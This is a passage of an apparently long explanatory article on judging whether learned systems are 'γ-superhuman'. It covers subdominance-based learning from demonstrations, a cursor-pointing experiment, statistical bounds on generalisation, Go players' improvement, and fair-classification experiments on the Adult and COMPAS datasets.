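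Without rescaling, subdominance depends on the sizes of the differences, so a behaviour can have low subdominance and a low γ. With slopes of 1, a behaviour that narrowly loses to every demonstration has an average penalty of just over 1, while one that comfortably dominates 80% of them but loses to the rest by 10 units on one feature has an average penalty of 2.2.

The theorem also gives a weaker result when the program adds up the penalties. For each feature, the behaviour matches or beats some share of the demonstrations. Minimising the sum of the penalties maximises the total of these shares, but this does not guarantee a high γ. The cursor experiment used the sum, with fixed features and a linear cost, so the evidence that the method increases γ in practice comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

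### The cursor experiment

Twenty people without motor impairments each completed 300 pointing tasks. In each task, they moved the cursor to a circle with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, placed at random on the screen at least 200 pixels away. The computer recorded the cursor's position 100 times a second. Ziebart and colleagues used 200 of each person's tasks for training and the other 100 for testing, so the test data show how the methods handle new targets but not how they compare with new people.

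Before training, they removed the stationary periods at the start and end of each movement and any jumps that lasted a single reading. Each cleaned movement Pareto dominated its raw version, so leaving the noise in would not have increased subdominance. It would, however, have distorted a method that fits the average.

The six cost features describe the cursor's movement along two axes, one running straight from the starting point to the target and the other running sideways. On each axis, the features are the sums over time of squared position, squared velocity and squared acceleration, with position measured from the target's centre. They come from *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell, 2012), which treated cursor movements as approximate solutions to control problems to predict which target a person was heading for. With squared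 costs and simple dynamics, a standard technique, linear-quadratic regulation, can compute the best path exactly.

The three sideways features mattered little. A program with any positive weight on sideways position moves in a straight line, which dominates every human movement on that axis. Along the line to the target, a path with lower velocity costs than a demonstration usually had lower acceleration costs too. The trade-off was therefore mainly between distance from the target and velocity.

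These two conflict. Suppose the cursor starts at distance d and moves to the centre of the target at constant speed in T time steps. Its squared distances add up to about d²T/3, as the distance shrinks steadily from d to zero, and its squared velocities add up to d²/T. Doubling the speed halves the first sum and doubles the second, so if two people move at different constant speeds, neither dominates the other.

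Moving fast at first and slowing down on the way is more efficient than moving at constant speed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two costs is at least about d⁴/4, a limit attained by a cursor whose speed is always proportional to the remaining distance. At constant speed, the product is d⁴/3. This difference is too small for one path to dominate many constant-speed movements. Even ignoring acceleration, a program that attains the limit and dominates constant-speed movements lasting from 0.6 to 0.8 seconds will not dominate any shorter or longer ones. One path can dominate people of widely different speeds only if their movements contain more waste than this, such as pauses and corrections.

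Ziebart and colleagues computed the best path under the weights each method learned and compared it with the test demonstrations. The path from their method dominated 78% of the demonstrations, meaning it was at least as good under any non-negative weights. The path from maximum-entropy learning dominated 50%.

The learned weights help explain the difference. Maximum-entropy learning put a large weight on acceleration towards the target, because it is designed to account for the variation in all the demonstrations. The subdominance method gave acceleration very little weight and mainly traded off distance against velocity. The maximum-entropy model matches people's features only on average, and the single best path under its weights can be quite unlike what people do. The maximum-entropy path was further from the demonstrations than the subdominance path, even when measured with the maximum-entropy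 weights.

### How high is 78%?

Both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often one person's demonstration dominates another's. In the example of five demonstrations, a randomly chosen one dominates another only 35% of the time, because A, B and C do not dominate each other. Ziebart and colleagues do not report this rate for cursor movements. For other tasks, Shah and colleagues later addressed the problem by dividing a system's rate by the rate for randomly chosen demonstrations.

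There is, however, an upper limit on how many human movements could do as well. Memarrast and colleagues note that if dominance has to be strict, at most a share of 1 − γ of the population can be γ-superhuman, which is 22% for γ = 78%. Among the movements that dominate at least 78% of the population, at least one dominates none of the others, so everything it dominates must lie outside this group. The group can therefore make up at most 22% of the population. The true share may be much lower, since often neither of two human movements dominates the other.

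The percentage also depends on the choice of features. A system that dominates a demonstration on seven features must dominate it on any six of them, so adding a feature can lower a given path's γ but never raise it. If a program beat 96% of demonstrations on each feature, and the features were independent, it would dominate 78% of them on six features and 61% on twelve. Cursor features are far from independent, so the real effect would depend on which ones were added. The six features did not include completion time, which people may well care about. A path that slows down as it approaches the target could do well on squared distance and still arrive later than a person's.

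The computer had physical advantages too. It calculated its path instead of moving a mouse by hand, so it had no tremor, accidental overshoot or reaction time. Ziebart and colleagues removed the stationary period at the start of each recording, but they acknowledge that some still contain small movements from before the person responded to the target. Waiting far from the target adds to the distance cost, so some of the computer's advantage may come from not having to notice where the target was. This still counts as better performance, but the comparison with people is less informative about the learning method than the comparison with maximum-entropy learning, whose computed path had the same advantages.

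### Cleaning the data first

Someone who wants to keep the maximum-entropy method might remove poor demonstrations before training. Ziebart and colleagues tested this by removing the slowest movements for each task from the training data, in increasing proportions. Completion time is a reasonable indicator of quality in pointing, but most complicated tasks don't have one that simple.

Maximum-entropy learning improved most with the first removals, which suggests that a few very poor movements had caused much of its poor performance. Its best result was 72%, below the 78% that the subdominance method achieved with no removals. The subdominance method gradually got worse as movements were removed, because some of them were support demonstrations that resembled movements in the test data. Maximum-entropy learning did better once 70% or more of the training movements were removed, leaving at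 most six of the 20 for each task.

This reversal happened only when the test data still contained the slow movements. When Ziebart and colleagues removed the slowest movements from the test data as well, their method did better at every level of cleaning. These results fit the method's design, which is to dominate the population that its training data represent. Training only on fast people and testing on everyone changes that population. A slow movement can also be good by some measures, since it may have a very low velocity cost. In the five-demonstration example, removing the slowest three would discard C, the most accurate, along with D and E. Training would then no longer push the learner to be as accurate as C.

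Finally, Ziebart and colleagues tested how much the learned behaviour depends on the particular sample. For each of the 100 test tasks, they learned a cost function from that task alone and compared the resulting path with the path from all 200 training tasks. They measured the extra cost of the single-task path under the weights the same method had learned from the full training set. The extra cost averaged 1.03% for the subdominance method and 3.68% for maximum-entropy learning. By this measure, a few unusual movements affect maximum-entropy learning more than three times as much. The test measures stability rather than quality, since a method that always produced the same bad path would have an extra cost of zero. The result still matters because the subdominance method also dominated more of the test demonstrations.

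## From recorded demonstrations to people who were never recorded

In the cursor experiment, the path learned by minimising subdominance dominated 78% of the test demonstrations. The same 20 people supplied the test demonstrations and the training data. A claim that a system is γ-superhuman is about the whole reference population, and usually nobody has recorded most of it. How far a result extends to unrecorded people depends on how the researchers chose the people they recorded, and on whether the system learned from the performances it later had to beat.

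### Beating everyone in a sample

Suppose that N people, drawn at random from a population, do a task with one measure that never produces ties, such as very precisely recorded time. The next person comes from the same population, so each of the N + 1 people is equally likely to be the fastest. The chance that the newcomer beats the best of the first N is therefore

1 / (N + 1).

On average, 1/21 of the population, or about 5%, would beat the best of a random sample of 20 people, so a system that exactly matches that best person beats about 95% of the population on average. But some samples contain nobody very good, and the chance that more than 10% of the population would beat the best of the 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

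The argument requires only that the order in which people arrive carries no information about how well they do. Statisticians call such a sequence of results *exchangeable*. Troffaes and Basu note in *A Cantelli-type inequality for constructing non-parametric p-boxes based on exchangeability* that independent draws from one population are always exchangeable, but the reverse is not always true.

If a system matches the best recorded value on each of k cost features, it fails to dominate a new person only when that person sets a record on at least one feature. The probability of this is at most k/(N + 1). With six features and 20 recorded people, the bound is 6/21, or 29%. In the example of five demonstrations, a system at (2, 2) dominates all five, but the bound guarantees only that it would dominate two-thirds of the population on average.

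These calculations concern a system whose level depends on the sample. A developer more often has a finished system and wants to know what a clean sweep of N new people proves. If the system beats a share γ of the population, it beats all N independently sampled people with probability γᴺ. When γ is low, a long clean sweep is unlikely. The usual 95% standard rules out every value of γ for which the observed result would have had a chance of 5% or less, so the sample must be large enough that

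γᴺ ≤ 0.05, or N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(γ).

For γ = 0.95 this gives 58.4, so the developer needs 59 people. For γ = 0.99 it gives 298.1, so the developer needs 299. A similar calculation covers a system that loses to exactly one person.

| Share of the population, with 95% confidence | People needed if the system beats them all | People needed if it loses to one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
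| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

"Beats" can mean Pareto dominance here, since the calculation uses only whether the system beats each person. A system that dominates 59 randomly chosen people on six features is 0.95-superhuman for those features, with 95% confidence. Dominating 20 people is enough to call it about 0.86-superhuman at the same confidence level.

The confidence level describes the procedure and does not mean that γ has a 95% probability of being above 0.95. That probability would also depend on how plausible it was, before the test, that the system was this good.

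### Why no sample proves that γ is 1

Suppose one person in 10,000 would beat a system, so it is not uniformly superhuman. A random sample of 299 people has a 97% chance of including none of these people, in which case the system would have a perfect record. In a population of 100 million adults, 10,000 people could still beat it. A larger sample lowers the share of the population that could plausibly beat the system without appearing in the sample. That share falls to 0.1% with 2,995 people, but it never reaches zero.

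To reach γ = 1, a developer needs more information. If the population is small and fixed, such as the current employees of one air traffic control centre, it may be possible to test everyone. Physical limits can also help, and Ziebart and colleagues suggest using ones such as human reaction time to tighten their guarantees. If no person can respond to a light in less than a tenth of a second, a machine that responds in a hundredth of a second beats everyone on that feature, including people nobody has tested. Few features have such a clear limit, and it is much harder to say how accurate the most accurate person could be.

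The formula also assumes that the developer chose the system before seeing the results. Suppose a developer tests 20 systems, each of which beats exactly 95% of people. Each has about a 5% chance of beating all 59 people in a sample. If the systems lose to different people, so that their results are roughly independent, the chance that at least one beats all 59 is about 63%. Reporting only that system would make an ordinary result look like strong evidence. Training a system on demonstrations is a more extreme form of the same selection, because it compares a huge number of possible behaviours with the same people and keeps the one that does best.

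### The leave-one-out bound

The simplest protection is to test the system on people it did not learn from. When data are scarce, *leave-one-out* testing uses every demonstration for both training and testing. The experimenter removes one demonstration, trains on the others, and checks whether the trained system dominates the one removed. The experimenter repeats this for each demonstration and calculates the share of failures.

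MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* gives a short proof that this share is a fair estimate. If all the examples are drawn independently from one population, it makes no difference on average which one is left out. Leaving out each of n + 1 examples in turn therefore gives, on average, the failure rate on a new example after training on n. Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, call the estimate "almost unbiased" because it applies to a machine trained on one example fewer than the experimenter has.

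For support vector machines, the number of failures can be bounded without retraining. An example that is not a support vector lies on the correct side of the boundary, beyond the margin, and removing it does not move the boundary. The machine therefore still classifies it correctly, so only support vectors can be misclassified when removed. *Hyperplane bounds for neural feature mappings* (2022) credits this observation to *Bounds on Error Expectation for Support Vector Machines* (Vapnik and Chapelle, 2000).

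Ziebart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to demonstrations. One that lies beyond the margin on every feature is already dominated and has no influence on training. Only the support demonstrations can cause failures, so on average

γ ≥ 1 − (number of support demonstrations) / N.

If 30 of 200 demonstrations are support demonstrations, the bound is 1 − 30/200 = 0.85. A demonstration that supports several features counts once.

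System T, at (2.5, 2.5), shows why the bound is conservative. With slopes of 1, A and B are support demonstrations for time, and B and C are for error. Three of the five demonstrations therefore count as possible failures, so the bound is 0.4, although T dominates 60% of the five. The difference comes from B, which T dominates by less than the margin. Kowalczyk shows in *Sparsity of data representation of optimal kernel machine and leave-one-out estimator* that, for a broad class of classifiers, the key inequalities become exact if an example inside the margin counts as an error.

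The bound holds only on average over possible training samples, so one unlucky sample can produce a worse system. This is a weaker guarantee than the 95% confidence that comes from beating 59 new people.

The cursor experiment added up the penalties on the six features, and for this version Ziebart and colleagues give a separate guarantee for each feature. If 5% of the demonstrations support each feature, the system on average beats at least 95% of the population on each one, but it may beat only 70% on all six at once.

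### When removing an easy demonstration matters

The proof relies on the claim that removing a demonstration beyond the margin does not change what the program learns. This is true of support vector machines because their training problem is convex, so if no small change improves a solution, no large change does either. The training problem in learning from demonstrations need not be convex.

Suppose a program can behave in only two ways, with time and error of (1, 5) or (5, 1), and the two demonstrations are X at (3, 7) and Y at (7, 4). With slopes of 1, the first behaviour has a penalty of 0 against X and 2 against Y, and the second has 3 against X and 0 against Y. The program chooses the first because its total is 2 rather than 3. X is not a support demonstration, but removing it still changes the choice. The totals become 2 and 0, so the program switches to the second behaviour, which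 does not dominate X because it is slower.

Ziebart and colleagues do not mention this problem in their theorem. In their 2025 version, Shah and colleagues add a condition that prevents the switch in this example. They require the attainable combinations of features to form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of two attainable combinations is also attainable. A program that can mix (1, 5) and (5, 1) can reach (3, 3), whose total penalty is only 1. The condition may fail in a task with two distinct strategies and nothing useful between them, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

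The bound is also weaker for classifiers that choose their decisions randomly. To extend it to these classifiers, Memarrast and colleagues have to count every reference decision that supports any output the classifier might produce. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, gives every possible set of decisions at least a tiny probability. Some of those sets are so bad that almost every human decision beats them on at least one measure, so nearly all the reference decisions count and the bound falls towards zero. They acknowledge that the bound is useful only if the classifier fits the training data so closely that it becomes deterministic or nearly so.

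### The Chebyshev-type bound

Ziebart and colleagues give another bound based on the sizes of the penalties rather than the number of support demonstrations. A system that fails to dominate a demonstration is worse on at least one feature. The penalty for that feature is α times the deficit, plus 1, so the subdominance is at least 1. The chance of failing to dominate a new demonstration is therefore no greater than the chance that its subdominance is at least 1.

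If the known values average well below 1 and vary little, such a high value should be rare. Chebyshev's inequality makes this precise. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a value at least a distance d from the mean is no more than σ²/d². The distance from the mean to 1 is 1 − μ. When μ and σ come from a sample of N values, the bound needs a small correction and becomes

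γ ≥ 1 − 1/N − ((N² − 1)/N²) × σ²/(1 − μ)², for μ below 1.

With N = 100 and μ = σ = 0.2, the fraction σ²/(1 − μ)² is 0.04/0.64 = 0.0625, and the bound is about 0.93. If σ is 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.25 and the bound drops to 0.74. For T and the five demonstrations, the summed penalties have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.76, so the bound is far below zero and gives no information.

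The formula gives a somewhat weaker guarantee than it could, because Chebyshev's inequality also allows for values far below the mean, which are favourable here. Cantelli's inequality allows only for values far above it. With a known mean of 0.2 and standard deviation of 0.4, this raises the guaranteed share from 0.75 to 0.80. Troffaes and Basu prove a version for estimated means and standard deviations, but it requires the values to have a known range.

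### Do the training values qualify?

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires the subdominance values in its formula to be independent and from the same distribution, but the proof calculates them from the demonstrations that trained the system. Even if the demonstrations are independent, these values are not, because each depends on the learned behaviour, which depends on all the demonstrations. Training also directly lowers these values. The next person's value played no part in training, so it is not exchangeable with the others.

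An example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 20 demonstrations have six unrelated features, and a program just beats the best recorded value on each. With steep enough slopes, its subdominance is practically zero for every demonstration, so the Chebyshev-type formula gives γ ≥ 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. But a new person has a 20/21 chance of not beating the recorded best on a given feature, and a (20/21)⁶ chance of not beating it on any of the six, so the program dominates only about 75% of the population on average. The penalty on steep slopes discourages such a solution but does not exclude it.

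The leave-one-out bound handles this case correctly. The six records belong to at most six demonstrations, the support demonstrations, so the bound is never lower than 0.70 and averages about 0.74, just below the true figure. It allows for training because its proof relies on hypothetically repeating the training with each demonstration left out in turn.

Fresh demonstrations would make the subdominance values independent, but Troffaes and Basu prove their inequality only for a multiple of the standard deviation chosen in advance. Ziebart and colleagues need the multiple that reaches exactly 1, (1 − μ)/σ, which depends on the sample. Suppose that 10% of people beat a fixed system and that everyone else gives a subdominance of 0.1. About 12% of samples of 20 people include nobody who beats the system. In those samples σ is zero and the formula gives 0.95, although the true γ is 0.90.

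With fresh demonstrations, an easier method is to count how many the system dominates. If it dominates 78 of 100 independently sampled people, the true share of people it dominates is at least about 70% with 95% confidence, with no assumption about the sizes of the penalties. The Chebyshev-type bound is more useful as a reason to train a system for subdominance that is low and even than as a guarantee of how good the trained system is.

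### Four kinds of extension

Both bounds refer to "the population distribution", but a researcher may want to generalise a result to new people, new tasks or new conditions. Each of these generalisations needs its own random sample.

| Extension | What the researcher must sample at random | What the cursor experiment did |
|---|---|---|
| New performances by the same people | Attempts by those people | Tested the system on attempts that it had not learned from |
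| New people | People | Used the same 20 people for training and testing |
| New tasks | Tasks | Held out 100 of the 300 tasks at random |
| Changed conditions | Conditions | Kept the conditions the same |

Ziebart and colleagues split their data by task, so the 78% is better evidence about new targets and further movements by these 20 people than about people who were not recorded. To test the program on new people, they could have trained it on 19 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each person.

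A random sample of people has to come from the population that the claim is about. The 20 participants had no motor impairments, so they cannot represent people with a tremor, however many movements they make. People with a tremor would probably be easier for a system to dominate, but professional video-game players might be harder. If such players make up 2% of a population, a random sample of 20 has a 67% chance of including none. Even a sample of 2,000 would include none if the researchers recruited only in a place where these players never go.

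New tasks raise the same issue. The held-out targets had the same three sizes as the training targets and, like them, were at least 200 pixels away. The program's results on these targets show that it did not merely learn particular screen positions. The random split gives no information about different kinds of task, such as a target that is three pixels wide or one that moves.

### Many attempts by few people

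The held-out tasks gave 2,000 performances, 100 from each person. If a system dominates one movement by a slow, hesitant person, it will probably dominate that person's next movement too, so the second movement adds less information than a movement by somebody new. The uncertainty around 78% is therefore probably larger than the 2 percentage points or so either way that it would be if the performances were independent.

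A standard formula converts such data into an equivalent number of independent performances. For m attempts by each of n people, it is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between two results from the same person. If ρ is zero, the 2,000 performances count in full. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 180, and the uncertainty rises to about 6 points. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 40, and the uncertainty is about 13 points. If each person's results are always the same, they are worth 20, one for each person. Ziebart and colleagues do not report how much the dominance rate varied from person to person, so nobody can tell from the paper which of these figures is closest. The people also shared the same targets, so one awkward target affects 20 results at once.

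Repeated attempts also affect the leave-one-out bound. Suppose that ten people give 20 demonstrations each and that 30 of the 200 are support demonstrations. The formula gives a bound of 0.85. But to predict how the system compares with a new person, the experimenter has to remove all 20 of one person's demonstrations at once, and everyone who gave even one support demonstration is a possible failure. The bound for new people is therefore 0.8 if the 30 come from only two people, and zero if every person gave at least one.

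### Changed conditions

When conditions change, the old sample no longer comes from the right distribution, but it may still be useful if the change is small. If the system behaves as before and the new distribution of human performances differs from the old one in no more than 10% of its probability, γ can fall by at most 0.10, for example from 0.95 to 0.85. Knowing that the difference is this small requires recording people under the new conditions or having another good reason to believe it.

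Often the system's behaviour changes too. If the cursor starts to respond differently, a program that plans from learned cost weights needs a model of the new dynamics. Programs that copy actions can drift into unfamiliar situations. Ziebart and colleagues note that methods for correcting this drift can work when the demonstrations cover enough situations, but that a large change may require new demonstrations.

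Their data-cleaning test is direct evidence that such a change matters. The subdominance method lost its lead over maximum-entropy learning when the training data contained only the fastest movements but the test data still included the slow ones.

Shah and colleagues say that their guarantees hold even when a demonstrator's standards change with experience or fatigue. This is true in a limited sense, because a dataset can mix attempts by fresh and tired people. But their theorem assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws from one distribution. If a fifth of the recorded attempts come from tired people, the guarantee covers a future in which that share stays the same, but not one in which everyone is more experienced than anyone in the data.

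### When the population improves

People get better, and a system's γ can fall as a result. If everyone in the five-demonstration example learns to work one unit faster, B moves from (3, 3) to (2, 3) and T no longer dominates it. The share of demonstrations that T dominates falls from 60% to 40%, although T has not changed.

Go is an unusual case because a superhuman program seems to have helped people improve. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions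 after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that were new for the position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

This study scores moves with a Go program, so a player who memorises the moves that programs usually choose will score well. The higher score reflects a real improvement if those moves win games, but it may overstate how much better players understand positions they have not studied. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found that professionals' moves improved, especially early in the game, where prepared moves are most useful. Younger players improved more than older ones, and less skilled players improved more than the best.

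Uneven improvement like this changes both the level and the shape of the human distribution. If weaker players improve most, the average rises faster than the best performance, so a system can lose much of its lead over the average player while keeping most of its lead over the champion. Using a sample of professionals from 2015 to estimate a program's standing among those of 2021 would therefore produce an error whose size depends on whether the program is compared with, for example, the average or the champion. The leading Go programs are so far ahead that they would count as superhuman by any of these comparisons, but a system that only narrowly beat the players of 2015 would need a new test.

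## Fair classification: outperforming noisy decisions on several measures at once

Decisions about people, such as whom to hire or release on bail, can be wrong and can also treat one group worse than another. In 2023, Memarrast and colleagues applied the γ-superhuman standard to such decisions. Their system is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories (here "yes" and "no"). The cost features are the classifier's error and three measures of unfairness. Each demonstration is a batch of decisions, because differences between groups can't be measured from a single decision.

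### Four measures and why they conflict

*Prediction error* is the share of decisions that turn out to be wrong. The three fairness measures are gaps between two groups, and a smaller gap is better. In hiring, with men and women as the groups, they work as follows:

- The *demographic parity* difference is the gap between the share of men hired and the share of women hired.
- The *equalized odds* difference compares people with the same true qualification. It is the gap in hiring rates among the qualified or among the unqualified, whichever is larger.
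- The *predictive rate parity* difference compares people who received the same decision. It is the gap in the share who are qualified, among those hired or among those rejected, whichever is larger.

*Distributionally-Robust and Specification-Robust Fairness for Machine Learning* (Memarrast, 2023) illustrates the measures with examples involving 27 male and 18 female applicants, of whom nine men and nine women are qualified. The decisions of the first two recruiters below come from two of these examples. The third recruiter makes no mistakes.

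| | Recruiter 1 | Recruiter 2 | Perfect recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and unqualified men hired | 5 and 1 | 2 and 4 | 9 and 0 |
| Qualified and unqualified women hired | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 9 and 0 |
| Prediction error | 36% | 44% | 0% |
| Demographic parity difference (points) | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Equalized odds difference (points) | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive rate parity difference (points) | 58 | 17 | 0 |

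Recruiter 1 hires 22% of the men and 22% of the women, so demographic parity holds exactly, but hires five of the nine qualified men and only one of the nine qualified women. Recruiter 2 satisfies two of the fairness measures by hiring 22% of everybody, qualified or not. The perfect recruiter violates demographic parity because half of the women are qualified but only a third of the men are.

This conflict arises whenever the groups differ in the share who are qualified. Call that share p, and suppose that a recruiter hires qualified people with probability t and unqualified people with probability u. Equalized odds requires t and u to be the same for both groups. The share of a group that the recruiter hires is then

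tp + u(1 − p) = u + (t − u)p.

If p differs between the groups, these shares are equal only when t = u, meaning that qualifications don't affect the decision. Equalized odds and predictive rate parity can both hold only if the recruiter gets every decision right or every decision wrong. So no set of decisions can satisfy all three measures. Memarrast and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan for this kind of impossibility.

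### A standard for people who disagree

Most methods for fair classification deal with the conflict by giving each measure a weight and minimising the total, but people disagree about which weights to choose. In their slides, Memarrast and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where the computer science and civil engineering departments may have different ideas of fairness. A researcher could infer each department's weights by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes, but would still have to decide how much each department's weights should count.

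Comparing a classifier with human decisions avoids having to choose the weights. If the classifier's decisions dominate a batch of human decisions, both departments should prefer the classifier's, whatever weights they use. The same holds for anyone whose dissatisfaction never falls when one of the measures rises. Memarrast and colleagues argue that outperforming people often enough on all the relevant measures may be sufficient reason to replace human decision-makers. They acknowledge that if the right weights are known, a classifier trained for those weights should do better than theirs.

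The guarantee excludes anyone who wants a particular group to do badly, which Memarrast and colleagues consider an advantage. It also excludes people with a more reasonable interest in which group is ahead. Suppose the human decisions favour men by 10 points and the classifier favours women by 8. The classifier has the smaller gap, but a male applicant may well prefer the human decisions. Any kind of fairness left out of the measures also has no effect on the classifier, even if people care about it.

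Memarrast and colleagues train the classifier using subdominance, the same measure of distance from dominance as in the cursor experiment. The program draws batches of decisions from the classifier and adjusts the classifier to make batches with low subdominance more likely. It does not need to infer anyone's weights first.

### How many people can be γ-superhuman?

Memarrast and colleagues state that at most a fraction 1 − γ of people can be γ-superhuman if dominance has to be strict. For the cursor movements, this limit was 22%.

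To prove this for a finite group of N people, let H be the set of people who each strictly dominate at least γN members of the group, and take the person in H whose measures have the highest total. Anyone whom this person strictly dominates has an even higher total, so these people, of whom there are at least γN, must all be outside H. The two sets together cannot exceed the whole group, so

|H| + γN ≤ N, and therefore |H| / N ≤ 1 − γ,

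where |H| is the number of people in H. The proof needs strict dominance because, without it, five people with identical results would all dominate one another and all count as uniformly superhuman.

The five-demonstration example reaches this limit when γ is 0.4. A (2, 6), B (3, 3) and C (6, 2) each strictly dominate D (8, 8) and E (9, 9), so three of the five demonstrations (60%) are 0.4-superhuman. When γ is 0.6, the limit allows two of the five to qualify, but none does.

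Memarrast and colleagues conclude that a system exceeds the limit of the human distribution if more than a fraction 1 − γ of its performances are γ-superhuman. For example, if γ is 0.96, at most 4% of human performances can reach that level, so a classifier that reached it on 10% of batches would exceed the limit.

This compares the system with a person picked at random, so it does not show that the system is better than the best people. System S, at (4, 4), always dominates D and E, so it is 0.4-superhuman 100% of the time, compared with a human limit of 60%. Yet B is better than S on both features, and if B's demonstrator performed at (3, 3) every time, that person would exceed the limit too. The conclusion is much more informative when γ is close to 1, because few people, if any, can then match the system.

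### The experiment

Memarrast and colleagues tested their method on two standard datasets. Adult contains census data on 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains data on 6,172 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Gender defines the groups in Adult, and race defines them in COMPAS.

Existing fair classifiers, not people, produced the reference decisions in this experiment, with 50 sets for each dataset. Memarrast and colleagues split each dataset in half at random and kept one half for testing. For each reference set, they split the other half again, trained a fair classifier on one part and recorded its decisions on the rest. For Adult, they used a post-processing method, which adjusts a classifier's outputs to reduce both error and the demographic parity difference. For COMPAS,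 they used a "fair log loss" method that aims for equalized odds. In a noisy version of the experiment, they flipped 20% of the true labels and group memberships at random before producing the reference decisions.

They compared their classifier with five others trained on the whole training half. The table gives the share of the 50 reference sets that each classifier outperformed on all four measures.

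| Method | Adult, no noise | Adult, 20% noise | COMPAS, no noise | COMPAS, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method (subdominance) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Weighted sum of error and all three fairness measures | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Post-processing for demographic parity | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |
| Fair log loss for demographic parity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
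| Fair log loss for equalized odds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The new method has the highest share in three of the four columns and ties for the highest in the other. Its 96% share for beating reference sets on all four measures is slightly too high, because the paper also reports that the classifier beat 94% of the same sets on demographic parity, and it cannot have beaten more sets on all four measures than on one of them. The two figures differ by one reference set.

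The baselines' figures for noisy data are harder to interpret. In the published version, Memarrast and colleagues added noise to the baselines' training data and reported new errors and fairness gaps for them. But the percentages are the same as in their preprint, so they may describe baselines trained on clean data.

The strongest result is on Adult without noise. The method that produced the reference decisions, when trained on the whole training half, outperformed only 16% of them. That method targets error and demographic parity. The new classifier did slightly better on both, and much better on the two measures that the older method does not target. Its equalized odds difference was 0.7 points, compared with 22 for the older method, and its predictive rate parity difference was 18 points, compared with 40. This shows that a classifier can improve on two neglected measures without getting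 worse on the others, but beating decision-makers who already care about all four would be harder.

### Weak references

On COMPAS without noise, both post-processing methods also outperformed every reference set, although neither was trained on subdominance. Both were more accurate than the new classifier and had smaller equalized odds differences.

| COMPAS, no noise | Prediction error | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive rate parity |
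|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 36.7% | 4.1 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| Post-processing for demographic parity | 34.6% | 1.0 | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | 36.3% | 4.1 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| Fair log loss for equalized odds | 45.2% | 10.3 | 2.9 | 12.4 |

The last row helps explain why the references were easy to beat. They came from the same fair log loss method, which gets about 45% of yes-or-no predictions wrong even when it trains on the whole training half. The new classifier outperformed all 50 reference sets but does not dominate this fully trained version, which has smaller differences in equalized odds and predictive rate parity. Giving the simulated decision-makers more data would have made the standard harder to meet.

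If a system dominates a set of decisions, it also dominates any set that is no better on any measure. Replacing each reference with a worse one can therefore only raise the system's γ or leave it unchanged, even though the system's decisions are the same. Memarrast and colleagues observed this pattern when they added noise gradually, and a small amount was enough for their classifier to outperform 100% of the references.

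A higher γ does not always mean better decisions. On Adult, the new method's γ rose from 96% to 100% when the references had 20% noise. Its prediction error fell from 21.1% to 19.4%, but its demographic parity difference grew from 2.6 to 3.1 points. On COMPAS, γ fell from 100% to 98% with noisy references, although the classifier became more accurate and its equalized odds difference shrank from 12.5 to 3.7 points. Comparing values of γ is therefore informative only for systems tested against the same references.

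For the same reason, a system can dominate unfair decision-makers without being fair. If every recruiter in a company hires qualified men 40 points more often than qualified women, a program with a gap of 35 points can be uniformly superhuman. Memarrast and colleagues say their method assumes that human decisions are well-intentioned but noisy versions of the trade-offs people want. They warn that if this assumption is false, the classifier may outperform people on every fairness measure and still not be fair enough.

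### From simulated decision-makers to real ones

The 50 reference sets are much less varied than 50 people would be. Any two share about half their cases, and one method with one fairness target produced all the sets for each dataset. The experiment therefore leaves out the disagreement about fairness that motivated the method being tested. The support-demonstration bound would at most cover further random splits of the same data, not other decision-makers.

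Memarrast and colleagues describe the decisions as synthetic and say they plan to test the method with human decisions. No such test appears to have been published. The closest later work, *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Blandin and Kash, 2024), instead infers the weights behind an expert's decisions so that a classifier can apply them to new tasks. Blandin and Kash point out that the 2023 method cannot do this because it never recovers the decision-maker's objectives. Their approach suits an expert worth copying, such as an admissions board with a reputation for fairness. They test it on Adult and two other datasets, which record incomes and house prices rather than human decisions.

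One difficulty of testing with real decisions, which the simulation avoids, is that employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Without that information, researchers can directly calculate only the demographic parity difference, because the other three measures depend on who was really qualified.

The other difficulty is that one person makes relatively few decisions. Suppose an even-handed recruiter considers 25 men and 25 women and gives each a 50% chance of being hired. Luck alone will produce an average gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups' hiring rates. An equally even-handed classifier that decides 22,600 cases, about the size of the Adult test half, will have an average gap of only about half a point. It would beat most such recruiters on demographic parity without being any fairer than they are. Scoring the classifier on batches of 50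 cases would remove this advantage.

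## Lunar lander and simulated robots: rankings and acceptable behaviour

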